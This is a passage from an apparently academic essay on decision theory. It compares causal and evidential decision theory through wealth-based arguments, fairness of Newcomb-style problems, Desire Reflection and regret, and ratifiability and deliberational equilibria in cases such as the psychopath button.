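However, the causal agent's 70 cents depend on her having no opinion about which bet she will make. Wells considers an agent that knows how it chooses. Suppose it hears that it will lose, and expects to back the Yankees. It should then conclude that the Yankees will lose, so CDT recommends the Red Sox. (The Yankees bet is better only if their chance of winning is above two-thirds.) If it expects to back the Red Sox instead, CDT recommends the Yankees. An agent that foresees this would pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series, and so would an evidential agent. Both would then back the Yankees and earn the same. So the case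 shows that EDT can look bad by the wealth test, but it doesn't clearly favor CDT.

### Giving everyone the same odds

Wells wants a case in which CDT wins and unequal opportunities can't explain the result. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box and can either pay $3,000 for it or have it free. So far, the agent has no reason to pay.

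He then adds a predictor and a light. After a coin toss has settled what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box. It turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and it has forecast that the agent will take the box for free. It leaves the light off if the box holds the bill and it has forecast that the agent will pay. Otherwise, it tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the light on. The agent can look at the light for free before choosing, but not looking costs $2,000.

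Suppose the predictor never errs. The table gives the average result for people who look at the light and how often they see each signal.

| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the box | +$3,000 (25%) | −$3,667 (75%) | −$2,000 |
| Takes the box free | +$2,667 (75%) | −$4,000 (25%) | +$1,000 |

When the light is on, an evidential agent reasons that if it pays, the predictor expected it to pay, and the light could then be on only if the box holds the cheque. Paying is therefore worth $3,000 for certain, while taking the box free carries a one-in-three chance of the bill and is worth about $2,667. When the light is off, paying again looks better, by about $333. So whatever the light shows, the agent pays $3,000 for a box it could have had for nothing. Wells gets the same preferences, with smaller gaps, for a predictor that is right 99% of the time. This is the same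 reversal as at the ballpark. Paying looks better under each signal but is worse overall, because people who pay usually see the light off.

The evidential agent can work all this out before looking. It expects to lose $2,000 on average if it looks and then pays for the box, so it pays $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box free, and averages −$1,000. The causal agent looks, takes the box free under either signal, and averages +$1,000. The same fair coin fills the box for both of them, and the forecast affects only the light. Wells concludes that the causal agent is richer because it decides better, and he gives up EDT.

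A defender of EDT might answer that the evidential agent loses money only because it can't bind itself to a plan. If it could commit to looking at the light and then taking the box for free, it would do so and earn as much as the causal agent. Wells replies that the causal agent can't bind itself either and still earns more, so this inability can't explain the difference between them.

Ahmed objected in 2020 that the two agents don't face the same decision at the first stage. The evidential agent knows it will follow EDT later, and the causal agent knows it will follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen. Isaacs and Levinstein side with Ahmed. Weatherson answers that if the objection works, it also works against the original argument. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent thinks the opaque box is empty, while the evidential agent thinks it is full. If a difference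 in what two agents expect of themselves makes it unfair to compare their winnings, then nobody can use the one-boxers' winnings against CDT. Weatherson seems right, and his answer rescues Wells's case as a reply to people who rely on the wealth argument, but it gives no reason to trust wealth comparisons in general.

### Weatherson's signalling game

Weatherson thinks that wealth comparisons prove too much, and gives a case in which the two agents expect the same things of themselves up to the point where they part. A fair coin lands where the player can see it and the predictor can't. The player announces "Up" or "Down". The predictor hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. These are the player's payoffs:

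| Coin and announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

The predictor wants to guess correctly. Before the game, it forecasts almost without error what the player plans to do after heads and after tails, and it uses that forecast to interpret the announcement. If it expects the same announcement either way, or hears one it didn't expect, it guesses at random.

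After heads, every player announces Up, since that pays at least 40 and Down pays nothing. After tails, the payoffs depend on the forecast. If the predictor expected Up after tails as well, it guesses at random, so Up is worth 34 on average and Down 22. If it expected Down after tails, it takes Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails, so Up is worth 40 and Down 44. An evidential player expects the forecast to match its choice, so it compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and announces Down. Over many games it gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

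Causal theorists disagree about this case because Up is better if the predictor expected Up and Down is better if it expected Down. Weatherson counts four positions in the literature, one of which has CDT giving the same answer as EDT. He uses a version, defended by Gallow and others, on which the player chooses the option with the higher total payoff across the two forecasts. Up scores 34 + 40 = 74 and Down scores 22 + 44 = 66. This player therefore announces Up whatever the coin shows, so the predictor learns nothing and guesses at random. The player's average payoff is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

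So the follower of this causal theory gets three times as much as the follower of EDT. But Weatherson doesn't think that this refutes EDT. Suppose that the prize were x instead of 400. The causal player's average is then (108 + x)/4, which is more than 42 only if x is above 60. At x = 50 the evidential player does better, by 42 to 39.5. Yet a player can win x only after heads, when both players do the same thing. They act differently only after tails, when x can no longer be won. So which player does better on average depends on a prize that neither theory gives them any reason to consider when they disagree.

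Weatherson concludes that the wealth test judges theories by how good they would have been to adopt at the start, and that an evidential agent can't consistently use this standard to support a theory that ignores it when choosing. He leaves open whether defenders of functional decision theory can use it. Policy regret does depend on x. The evidential player's plan has a policy regret of 85 when the prize is 400, and none when the prize is 50, because it is then the best of the four possible plans. People who judge whole plans can accept both results, so they are in a better position to use the wealth argument than the evidential theorists who made it famous.

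### Paying for better news

Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "managing the news" and treats the ostrich with its head in the sand as rational. Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right about EDT but chose the wrong example, and they offer a grimmer one. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem can't prove that EDT manages the news, because functional decision theory also recommends one-boxing and doesn't do so for the sake of good news.

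John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First he spends two rounds in a cell, where a light flashes once per round. If the coin landed tails, each flash is red with 90% probability and green with 10%, and these probabilities are reversed if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light to flash red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He has just seen red, and he is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees it.

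John can't affect the coin. But if he is someone who pays, red lights are a little less alarming, since some of them are red only because he rigged them. The easiest way to see this is to count how many red lights he sees on average.

| | Red lights after tails | Red lights after heads | Share of red lights that come after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| John never pays | 1.80 | 0.20 | 90.0% |
| John always pays | 1.89 | 0.29 | 86.7% |

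Someone who pays sees red twice whenever the first light is red. The expected number of red lights is therefore 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.89 after tails and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.29 after heads. So if John pays, he should put his chance of torture at 1.89 / (1.89 + 0.29) ≈ 86.7%, and if he doesn't, at 90%. An evidential agent that minds torture much more than losing a dollar or two will pay.

Philosophers disagree about how John should reason when two rounds feel exactly alike. On a minority view, he learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once, which makes the probability of torture about 84% whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order, so that no two experiences are the same. The 86.7% and 90% figures come from that version.

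The captors torture half of the people who pay and half of those who don't, and the payers are also a dollar or two poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein rewrite Ahmed and Price's four steps with "not paying" in place of "one-boxing", and the argument now counts against EDT. Ahmed could reply, as in the baseball case, that one should compare people who have the same evidence when they choose. Payers do better on that comparison, since a smaller share of their red lights precedes torture, but they achieved this by adding red lights that mean nothing. If that comparison favours John's paying, it is hard to see why anybody should trust it in Newcomb's problem.

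This case is probably the most damaging to EDT. It requires no predictor of bets or ball games, only an agent that knows it would do the same thing again in the same situation. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that EDT would plausibly give a different answer if it also required choices to be ratifiable, but they doubt that it should require this, because some problems have no ratifiable act. The case is not a problem for policy regret. A policy of paying costs money and leaves the chance of torture at one half, so the whole payment is policy regret, and a functional agent keeps its dollar just as a causal agent does.

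### When is a decision problem fair?

Two-boxers often add that Newcomb's predictor is biased because it rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky agrees that some games would be biased in that way. He imagines a powerful being that pays people who have a particular gene. Another pays people who follow the rule "describe your options in English and take the last one in alphabetical order", but not people who choose the same option for some other reason. Schwarz gives the example of a dinner at which people on record as supporting CDT order from a five-star menu, while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Winning any of these games is not evidence that the winner's way of making decisions is right.

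Yudkowsky's test is whether a problem's payoff depends on the agent's reasoning only through the choice it leads to. Newcomb's problem passes, because the predictor fills the opaque box for any agent it expects to take only that box, whether the agent follows EDT, follows functional decision theory or simply likes opaque boxes. On this view, only problems that pass the test should count for or against a theory, so CDT's poor result in Newcomb's problem counts against it.

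A two-boxer can object that the predictor rewards the agent's disposition to choose rather than the choice itself, since it acts before the agent chooses. In the rare case where someone with a one-boxing disposition takes both boxes, she leaves with $1,001,000. A disposition can also be worth having even if it leads to bad acts. For example, suppose a rich eccentric gives $1,000,000 every May to people who he can tell will burn a $100 note in June. It pays to be that sort of person in May, but burning the note in June still costs $100 and brings in nothing.

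The reply is that the eccentric, like the predictor, cares about the disposition only because of the act he expects from it. An agent facing a good predictor can't have the disposition and also plan to keep the $100. This shows that the eccentric isn't paying for a way of thinking as such, but it doesn't show that burning the note in June is rational. A causal theorist will say that the case is another version of Newcomb's problem and has the same answer.

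The test is also weaker than it may seem. Whether Wells's brain scan passes depends on whether a person with E who was firmly resolved to take both boxes would still find the million. And a problem can pass without favouring one-boxers. A second predictor, as accurate as the usual one, might put $2,000,000 in its own box B only for people who would take one box from it and both boxes from the usual predictor. This predictor also responds only to choices, yet someone who always one-boxes gets nothing from it. If an agent is more than about half as likely to meet this predictor as the usual one, its best policy is to take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. So even among problems that respond only to choices, the best policy depends on which predictors the agent expects to meet.

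Wells has a stricter idea of fairness. He requires that the agents whose winnings we compare had equal opportunities, meaning that the circumstances in which they chose did not differ systematically between groups. Newcomb's problem fails this requirement because the predictor gives one-boxers full boxes. His own case meets it because the forecast there controls a light and not the contents of the box. But this requirement excludes every problem in which the forecast affects how much the agent can win, and the dispute is about those problems. Yudkowsky's test allows them but counts an agent's opportunities as part of what it earned, which Rachel denies.

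Schwarz thinks the deadlock comes from disagreement about when two people face the same choice. He would compare people only when everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box, and then two-boxers always do $1,000 better. Ahmed compares people who have the same information, and then one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem. Functional decision theorists compare people in the same type of situation, even if they see different things. On that comparison, agents who follow functional decision theory do better than everyone else even when both boxes are transparent. Schwarz admits that he has no argument for his comparison that doesn't already assume his view of rational choice, and he thinks the other sides are in the same position.

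## Regret on learning what the boxes contain

Causal theorists also argue from regret. Arntzenius holds that nobody who decides rationally can expect in advance to regret the decision later, and uses Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien" as a motto. A one-boxer knows before she chooses that, once she sees what is in the boxes, she will wish she had also taken the $1,000. A two-boxer may wish she had been another type of person, but she never wishes, on seeing the contents, that she had left the $1,000 behind.

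### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius models his principle on one about belief that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed. Suppose someone is 30% confident of rain tomorrow and will hear a weather forecast tonight. The forecast may raise her confidence or lower it, but she should expect it to leave her at 30% on average. If she expected it to raise her confidence on balance, she should be more confident already. Desire Reflection makes the same demand of desires:

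Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)]

Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to the agent now, and Des₂(X) is how desirable it will be to her later. E₁ is the average over what she might later think, weighted by her present credences.

The principle allows changes of taste. As Arntzenius explains, someone can like bananas better today and know that she will like oranges better tomorrow. But the principle rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch. She would risk paying to change her order today and paying again to change it back. Arntzenius admits that she could see this coming and refuse to pay the first time, but he still finds such foreseeable switches worrying.

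His case against EDT requires only a weaker version, Weak Desire Reflection, under which learning new evidence should not by itself make the equation fail. This version does not cover desires that change because of a drug or a blow to the head.

### What Mary will want in an hour

Mary faces a small Newcomb problem. Box B holds $1 for certain. Box A holds $10 if a predictor expected her to take only box A, and nothing if it expected her to take both. These labels are the reverse of those in the original problem. The predictor is 90% reliable. Mary types her choice into a computer, and an hour later the game-master reads it and pays her. During that hour she sees what is in the boxes, but she is no longer quite sure what she typed.

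| Value to Mary under EDT | Before she sees the boxes | If box A is empty | If box A holds $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking only A | $9 | $0 | $10 |
| Taking both | $2 | $1 | $11 |

In the first column, the expected payoff is 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $0 = $9 for taking only box A and 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2 for taking both. So Mary prefers to take only box A, although she knows that within the hour she will prefer to have taken both, whatever she sees.

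The reversal arises because EDT uses credences conditional on the act. Before Mary looks, her credence that box A is full is 0.9 on the supposition that she takes only A, and 0.1 on the supposition that she takes both. After she looks, it is 1 or 0 on either supposition. If she starts out 50% confident that she will take only A, her credence that the box is full is 0.5, so she expects the later value of taking only A to average $5 and that of taking both to average $6. Before she looks, those values are $9 and $2. Van Fraassen's principle requires her ordinary credences to equal the average she expects them to have later, but it doesn't require this of her conditional credences.

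One could object that Mary has already chosen by the time she looks, and that a past act no longer has an expected utility. Arntzenius answers that Mary still has credences and utilities, so the formula still gives a number. He allows that some people might prefer to call it the value of news about her act, a concession that turns out to be important. Mary has to have forgotten her choice, because if she were certain that she had typed "only A", then "both" would have zero probability and EDT could not value it. For readers who dislike the forgetting, Arntzenius suggests a version in which Mary shares a bank account with Rosie, who does the choosing, and Mary sees the boxes without knowing what Rosie chose. The same reversal occurs, so the objection about past acts doesn't get rid of it.

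### Why the causal agent has no such regret

The proof starts from the causal formula for the value of an act:

U(a) = Σ P(K) × u(a, K)

Suppose that the agent is about to learn one of several pieces of information i. If the situation and the act together fix the outcome, information can't change u(a, K). It can only change her credence in each situation from P(K) to P(K | i), so that the act is then worth

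Uᵢ(a) = Σ P(K | i) × u(a, K)

Before she learns anything, she expects this value to average

Σ P(i) × Uᵢ(a) = Σ [Σ P(i) × P(K | i)] × u(a, K)

where the sum in square brackets runs over the pieces of information. That sum is just P(K), by the principle about belief, so the right-hand side is U(a) again. The causal agent's present valuation therefore always equals her expected later one.

In Mary's case, if her credence that box A is full is 0.5, taking only A is worth $5 and taking both boxes is worth $6. If she then sees $10 in A, the values become $10 and $11, and if she sees that A is empty, they become $0 and $1. These average $5 and $6. A hint that is equally likely to move her credence to 0.8 or to 0.2 gives the same averages, because the values become either $8 and $9 or $2 and $3.

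The proof needs causal situations detailed enough that each one, together with an act, determines the outcome. If the world is indeterministic, perhaps no situation does. Arntzenius then asks for situations that fix the chance of each outcome given the act. The agent must match her credences to those chances, and what she learns must concern the world before she acts. Under these conditions information still can't change the value of an act within a situation, and the averaging goes through. (He doesn't think that CDT escapes every kind of foreseeable regret, since an agent can also come to regret a choice on learning that she has made it.)

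But the proof works for any set of columns in a payoff table, causal or not, provided the agent weights them by her unconditional credences and keeps the payoffs fixed. Suppose Mary's columns are "forecast right" and "forecast wrong", with credences of 0.9 and 0.1. Taking only A is then worth $9 and taking both is worth $2, so she prefers one box and still satisfies Desire Reflection. If she began 50% confident of each choice, her credence that the forecast was right stays at 0.9 whatever she sees. She therefore still values box A at $9 even when she can see that it is empty, which is absurd but involves no change of mind.

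Arntzenius recognizes that the choice of columns matters. A causal agent who used "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet" as columns in the baseball case would satisfy Desire Reflection and lose 70 cents a game. So he adds a requirement that, in normal cases, an agent should choose columns that she doesn't expect to be correlated with her act. The contents of box A fail this requirement, and he makes an exception for them. The no-regret demand therefore counts against EDT's formula, but it doesn't justify using the contents of the box as columns. A causal theorist uses them because Mary can't affect what is in the box.

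### A friend who can see inside

Arntzenius defends Weak Desire Reflection by asking the reader to imagine a friend who starts with the same beliefs and utilities as the agent and then learns something more. The friend is not allowed to tell her what he learned, but he can advise her what to do, and surely she should take his advice. Her later self also differs from her only in having learned more, so she should already want what she expects that self to want.

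In Newcomb's problem, the friend looks inside the opaque box. *Can you control the past?*, an essay that defends one-boxing, takes this version from Gary Drescher and acknowledges that it makes two-boxing appealing. The agent doesn't need to ask the friend which choice would leave her richer, because the answer is to take both boxes whatever the friend sees.

Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, finds the argument persuasive and puts the principle behind it in terms of preferences. If someone prefers A to B on every possible answer to some question, she should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. The averaging proof shows that CDT obeys this rule too, under the same conditions, since an average of positive differences is positive. (Schwarz recalls having once worked out a proof that he can no longer find.)

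Breaking the rule can make an agent's best plan impossible to carry out. Suppose Mary registers a choice, sees the contents, and may then switch for 50 cents, and the predictor has forecast what she will end up taking. Under EDT, the plan of registering box A and sticking to it is worth $9, more than any other. But she won't stick to it, because whatever she sees, switching to both boxes gains her another dollar for 50 cents. If she foresees this, she will register both boxes from the start, which is worth $2, and she would pay almost $7 not to see the contents. The causal agent registers both boxes and has no reason to avoid looking.

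### When better information gives bad advice

Some better-informed advisers deserve no deference. In an earlier post, *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz imagines a lottery with $1 tickets. A ticket has a 50% chance of winning $1,000, and someone without a ticket has a 0.01% chance of winning the same prize through an administrative error. Mary should obviously buy a ticket. Later, when she has forgotten whether she bought one, she learns whether she won. Either way, she will hope she didn't buy a ticket, because winning $1,000 is better than winning $999 and losing nothing is better than losing $1. So she buys the ticket knowing that she will later hope she didn't, and Schwarz sees no mistake in what she does.

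He concludes that rationality does not require even ideal agents to satisfy Arntzenius's equation. He suggests instead a conditional principle that X should be desirable to degree x now, on the supposition that it will later be desirable to degree x. EDT satisfies this principle. Supposing that taking both boxes will later be worth $11 to Mary means supposing that box A holds $10, and on that supposition taking both is already worth $11 to her.

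A causal theorist can answer that Mary hopes she didn't buy a ticket only because she is comparing pieces of news. Suppose there is a fact about whether a ticket would win and a separate fact about whether the error would favour her without one, and that she is 50% confident that she bought. If she learns she lost, there is a two-thirds chance that she never bought a ticket and so missed an even chance of $1,000, which gives having bought one a causal value of about $332. If she learns she won, that value is about $999. Not buying is worth less than a dollar either way, so she has no causal regret. The lottery therefore refutes Desire Reflection only for news values. Defenders of EDT can say that violating the principle is no fault, since here everyone violates it in their hopes and buys the ticket anyway, while causal theorists can say that such hopes were never a guide to action.

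The blog post *Regrets?* (2009) treats the difficulty as one of motivation. Suppose someone who cares only about money faced Newcomb's problem yesterday and has forgotten what she chose. She should hope that she took one box. If she then learns what the boxes contained, she should hope that she took both, whatever the contents were. It seems pointless to call these hopes irrational. Yet the advice to listen to one's better-informed self sounds just as good for hopes as for choices. The friend argument therefore needs a reason why the desires that guide action should satisfy reflection when hopes needn't, and *Regrets?* finds none.

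Schwarz's later post offers something like one. He agrees that the principle fails for news values. Ahmed's book on EDT also has a counterexample, based on Simpson's paradox, in which dividing a population into groups can reverse an association (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simpson's Paradox*, 2021). The baseball bets follow this pattern. But Schwarz takes "prefer" to mean "regard as more choiceworthy", and in that sense he still finds the principle very plausible. Usually the agent doesn't know which act would be best in the light of all the facts, so she has to average over what she thinks possible. If she does know, her ignorance about everything else shouldn't matter, and in Newcomb's problem she knows that the best act in this sense is taking both boxes.

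Ahmed denies that any act is best in this objective sense. Such an act may not even be definable in EDT, because an agent who knew all the facts would know what she was going to do, and her credences conditional on her other options might be undefined. But evidential theorists still need to explain what is wrong with the principle when it is applied to ordinary questions, such as what is in a box.

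The natural answer is that the friend's information is correlated with the agent's choice. A friend who knows whether Mary will win the lottery, and who compares her options only in light of that news, will tell her to save her dollar. Mary should ignore this advice, because buying the ticket makes winning likely. So the friend argument must be restricted to information that is independent of the choice, and the two sides disagree about what "independent" means. Weirich (2015), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of Ahmed's book, describes the same disagreement about dominance. Ahmed requires the states to be evidentially independent of the options, while causal theorists require only causal independence. The contents of box A are causally but not evidentially independent of the choice. Whether the agent should listen to the friend therefore depends on which sense of independence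 matters, so I doubt the friend can persuade anyone who hasn't already decided that.

Ahmed also gives a case where he thinks everyone should reject the friend's advice. A soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink before tomorrow's battle, and a time-traveller offers to tell him whether he will survive. If he is going to die, the armour is a waste of money, and if he is going to survive, he doesn't need it. So he would prefer drink whichever answer he heard, but he should clearly buy armour as long as he doesn't know.

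Schwarz denies that the soldier would prefer drink whichever answer he hears. Suppose that armour cuts the risk of death from 50% to 10% and never makes a blow more dangerous. If the soldier hears that he will die and expects to go without armour, he should be 80% confident that armour would have saved him, so he has good reason to buy it. If he expects to wear it, he should conclude that it will fail, and he will wish he had bought the drink. He therefore lacks the settled preference for drink that the case requires. Schwarz suspects that people's intuitions about the soldier will divide as they do about Newcomb's problem, in which case the example would not advance the debate.

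### Regret over two choices

Causal theorists often say that a one-boxer knows she could have done better in her situation. Ahmed argues that they can't consistently hold this against her, because a causal agent who makes two choices in a row can be open to the same complaint. In his example, as Weirich describes it, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before opening the box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

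| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bets "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is more than 75% reliable, the causal agent bets "right" whichever boxes she has taken. If she took both, she gets $25, and whatever the forecast was, taking one box and betting "wrong" would have paid $50 more. If she took one box, taking both and betting "wrong" would have paid $50 more. She can work all this out before she starts.

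Weirich replies that an agent directly controls only the choice in front of her. When she bets, she has already taken the boxes, so we should assess the rationality of each choice against its own alternatives, not the pair against other pairs. A defender of CDT can therefore keep the could-have-done-better principle for single choices and reject it for sequences. The reply is coherent, and each choice on its own still satisfies Weak Desire Reflection. But it makes Piaf's maxim a weaker reason to follow CDT, because the causal agent foresees that she will regret her decisions taken together.

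### A friend who arrives before the forecast

Policy regret ranks the options in Mary's original choice the opposite way. If the predictor would be 90% reliable whatever her policy, two-boxing has a policy regret of $7 and one-boxing has none, even though a one-boxer always finds that she could have had another dollar.

A friend who advised Mary before the predictor made its forecast would tell her to make herself a one-boxer if she could, and Weirich notes that causal theorists agree. After the forecast, a friend would tell her to take both boxes. A causal agent can agree with both friends without violating Desire Reflection, because making oneself a one-boxer and taking one box are different acts with different effects. However, she can't plan on following both pieces of advice if the predictor is accurate.

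*Can you control the past?* counters the friend's advice with a case in which the player first tries Newcomb's problem with play money, as often as she likes. The opaque box is full every time she takes one box and empty every time she takes both, even if she changes her mind at the last moment. By the time the real boxes arrive, she feels that she can get only $1,000,000 or $1,000. The essay concedes that one-boxing is predictably regrettable in the sense that, on the causal reading of "could", she could have had an extra $1,000 in every one-boxing trial. It offers no deep reply to this point but still favours taking one box.

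## Regret on learning one's own choice

A causal agent never regrets her choice on seeing what is in the boxes, but she sometimes regrets it on learning what she chose. Her choice can be evidence about the world that counts against making it. She may then change her mind after deciding but before acting, even though nothing else has happened.

### The psychopath button

Andy Egan published the best-known case in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT. In Arntzenius's version, Johnny has a button that kills every psychopath. He would like them all dead, but not if he is one himself, because he very much wants to live.

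| | Johnny is a psychopath | Johnny is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| He pushes | −100 | +10 |
| He doesn't push | 0 | 0 |

Johnny thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath. But he thinks that pushing would be strong evidence of it: his credence is 90% on the supposition that he pushes and zero on the supposition that he doesn't. Pushing wouldn't turn him into a psychopath, so CDT uses the unconditional 1%, and pushing is worth

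0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

Not pushing is worth 0, so Johnny decides to push. Once he is sure that he will, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 90%, and pushing is worth

0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

(Arntzenius prints −80, a slip that doesn't affect his argument.) Johnny therefore regrets his decision before he pushes the button. If he instead becomes sure he won't push, he also becomes sure he isn't a psychopath. Pushing would then be worth 10, so he regrets that decision too.

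This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem. An agent who becomes sure of taking both boxes may expect less money than before, but taking both would still get the agent $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

Johnny also doesn't violate Desire Reflection, the principle that an option's present value should equal its expected later value. His 1% credence that he is a psychopath implies a credence of 1/90 that he will push, since 0.9 × 1/90 = 0.01. He therefore expects the later value of pushing to average 1/90 × (−89) + 89/90 × 10, which is again 8.9. For this reason, Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, warns against conflating Arntzenius's two uses of regret. Johnny's difficulty is that his own decision determines which news he gets, and he gets the bad news if he decides to push.

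An older case, which Gibbard and Harper discussed in 1978, has the same structure. A man knows that Death will come for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death follows an appointment book written weeks ago, which almost certainly names the city where the man will be. If survival is worth 10, then, as Fusco shows in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, going to a city is worth about 10 × (1 − the man's credence that he will go there). If he first thinks the book names Damascus, CDT recommends Aleppo. But Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, points out that once the man believes he is about to go to Aleppo, he has new information that makes Damascus look better. Philosophers call it decision instability when a theory's advice changes as the agent comes to expect to follow it.

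### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, proposed a test for whether a choice is stable. As Wedgwood explains in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, a choice passes the test, and is called ratifiable, if no other option has a higher expected utility assuming the agent makes that choice. Causal theorists apply the test to causal expected utility.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing passes the test and one-boxing fails it, because an agent sure of taking one box still values two-boxing at $1,000 more. Neither of Johnny's options passes. Once he is sure he will push, pushing is worth 89 less to him than not pushing, and once he is sure he won't, not pushing is worth 10 less than pushing.

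A strong "no regrets" rule based on this test forbids every unratifiable choice, while a weak one forbids an unratifiable choice only if a ratifiable one is available. None of Johnny's options is ratifiable, so the strong rule forbids them all. Wedgwood thinks this must be wrong, because Johnny clearly should leave the button alone. The weak rule forbids none of them, so it doesn't help Johnny choose.

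### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Arntzenius objects that a causal agent in Johnny's position can foresee regretting whatever he decides, though he doesn't claim a strong intuition about whether Johnny should push. His remedy, taken largely from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is to stop Johnny from going straight from "pushing looks best" to "I will push".

Let x be Johnny's credence that he will push. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.9x, and pushing is worth 10 − 99x. His state of indecision has a value too, the average of the values of the two acts weighted by his credence that he will do each. Johnny raises his credence in any act that is worth more than this average, revises his credence that he is a psychopath to match, recalculates, and repeats. Fusco gives several of Skyrms's rules for the size of each step. One of them is

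new credence in a = (k × old credence in a + c(a)) / (k + the sum of c over all acts)

Here c(a) is the amount by which act *a* beats the average, or zero if it doesn't, and a larger k means smaller steps. With k = 1,000, Johnny's credence that he will push climbs from 1.1% to 2.0%, 2.7% and 3.4%, and levels off near 10%. With k = 1, it jumps to about 90% and then falls back to about 1%, so the steps need to be small.

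Johnny reaches equilibrium when pushing and not pushing are worth the same, so 10 − 99x = 0. That makes x, his credence that he will push, 10/99, or about 10.1%, and his credence that he is a psychopath 1/11, or about 9.1%. Arntzenius prints 10/110 and 9/110 instead, but with those figures pushing would still be worth 1, and Johnny would have reason to keep adjusting his credences.

Arntzenius calls this deliberational decision theory. He shows that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many acts and situations, and if small changes in the rule's input credences make only small changes in its output credences. An ideally rational person would always be in equilibrium without going through the steps, and in the best equilibrium if there were several. If all the players in a game start with the same credences, treat each other's moves as independent, and know each other's rules of adjustment,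 their equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

In equilibrium, however, Johnny hasn't settled on an act. He has made what game theorists call a mixed decision, which usually means a decision to act at random with fixed probabilities. Arntzenius rejects that reading because people rarely carry a suitable randomising device, and because anyone who had one would face a different problem with infinitely many options. He tentatively takes a mixed decision to be the set of credences about one's own acts that one has at the end of rational deliberation. He admits it is odd that decision theory would then evaluate those credences without determining which acts are rational.

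### What a mixed decision is worth

Johnny must still either push or not push. If he finds himself pushing, he should think that he is probably a psychopath, however he came to do it. Plommer regards this as a serious difficulty for Arntzenius and for David Wallace, who proposed a similar solution in 2010. But Plommer's main objection is that they miscalculate the value of a mixed decision by averaging the values of the acts it might lead to. This method fails if whatever determines the act is correlated with whatever determines the payoff.

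Plommer illustrates the mistake with a bet about pets. Tom and Tim are brothers, equally likely to both be cats or both be dogs. A gambler can bet $100 at even odds that Tim is a cat or that Tim is a dog, and either bet is fair on its own. But if he must bet on "dog" when Tom is a cat and on "cat" when Tom is a dog, he is certain to lose.

A game-show host can set the same trap by putting $100 in whichever of two boxes he expects the contestant to leave shut. Box A comes with an extra $10. She ends her deliberation with a credence of 11/20 that she will open box A, so each box is worth $55 to her. If the host can foresee only this probability and places the money at random when he does, the mixed decision is also worth $55 and she has no reason to revise it. But if he foresees which box she will actually open, she never gets the $100, and her mixed decision is worth 11/20 × $10 = $5.50. When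 she reasons causally, she holds the money's location fixed as she imagines switching, so she judges that opening either box for certain would be $49.50 better.

The same method applies to Johnny. In equilibrium, each of his acts is worth 0, but the mixed decision is worth 10/99 × (−89), or about −9, because when it leads him to push, he nearly always dies. Plommer proves that the result holds for any choice between two unratifiable acts, provided that the act the agent ends up doing is equally good evidence about the world however she mixes. Mixing then gives her a third unratifiable option.

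One might object that a coin toss can't reveal whether Johnny is a psychopath. Plommer answers that if Johnny could use a coin toss to separate his act from his mental health, pushing would no longer be evidence of psychopathy, which would contradict the setup of the case.

The objection succeeds if mixing is something Johnny does. Plommer accepts that it doesn't affect Arntzenius's official reading, on which mixing is a state of belief and not a gamble. But on that reading, the theory only specifies how confident Johnny should be that he will push, and it can't guarantee that he won't regret what he does.

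### Choosing what one will regret

James Joyce reached nearly the same credences in 2012 for a different reason. Johnny initially gives himself a 1/90 chance of pushing, even though he rates pushing best. If he also believes that he does what he rates best, his beliefs conflict. He has free evidence about his own choice and what it indicates, and Joyce holds that he should use all of it before committing to an act. That makes the value of 8.9 only provisional, so CDT never required Johnny to act on it.

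Once Johnny has used his evidence, pushing and not pushing are worth the same, and Joyce says that he may do either. Johnny knows that he will regret whichever he does. Joyce does not consider this a fault, because he thinks rationality requires only that an agent maximise causal expected utility from beliefs that reflect all her evidence about what her acts would cause. Joyce therefore rejects both the weak and the strong "no regrets" rules. Plommer reports that Joyce thought only the mixed decision was free of regret but still allowed the others.

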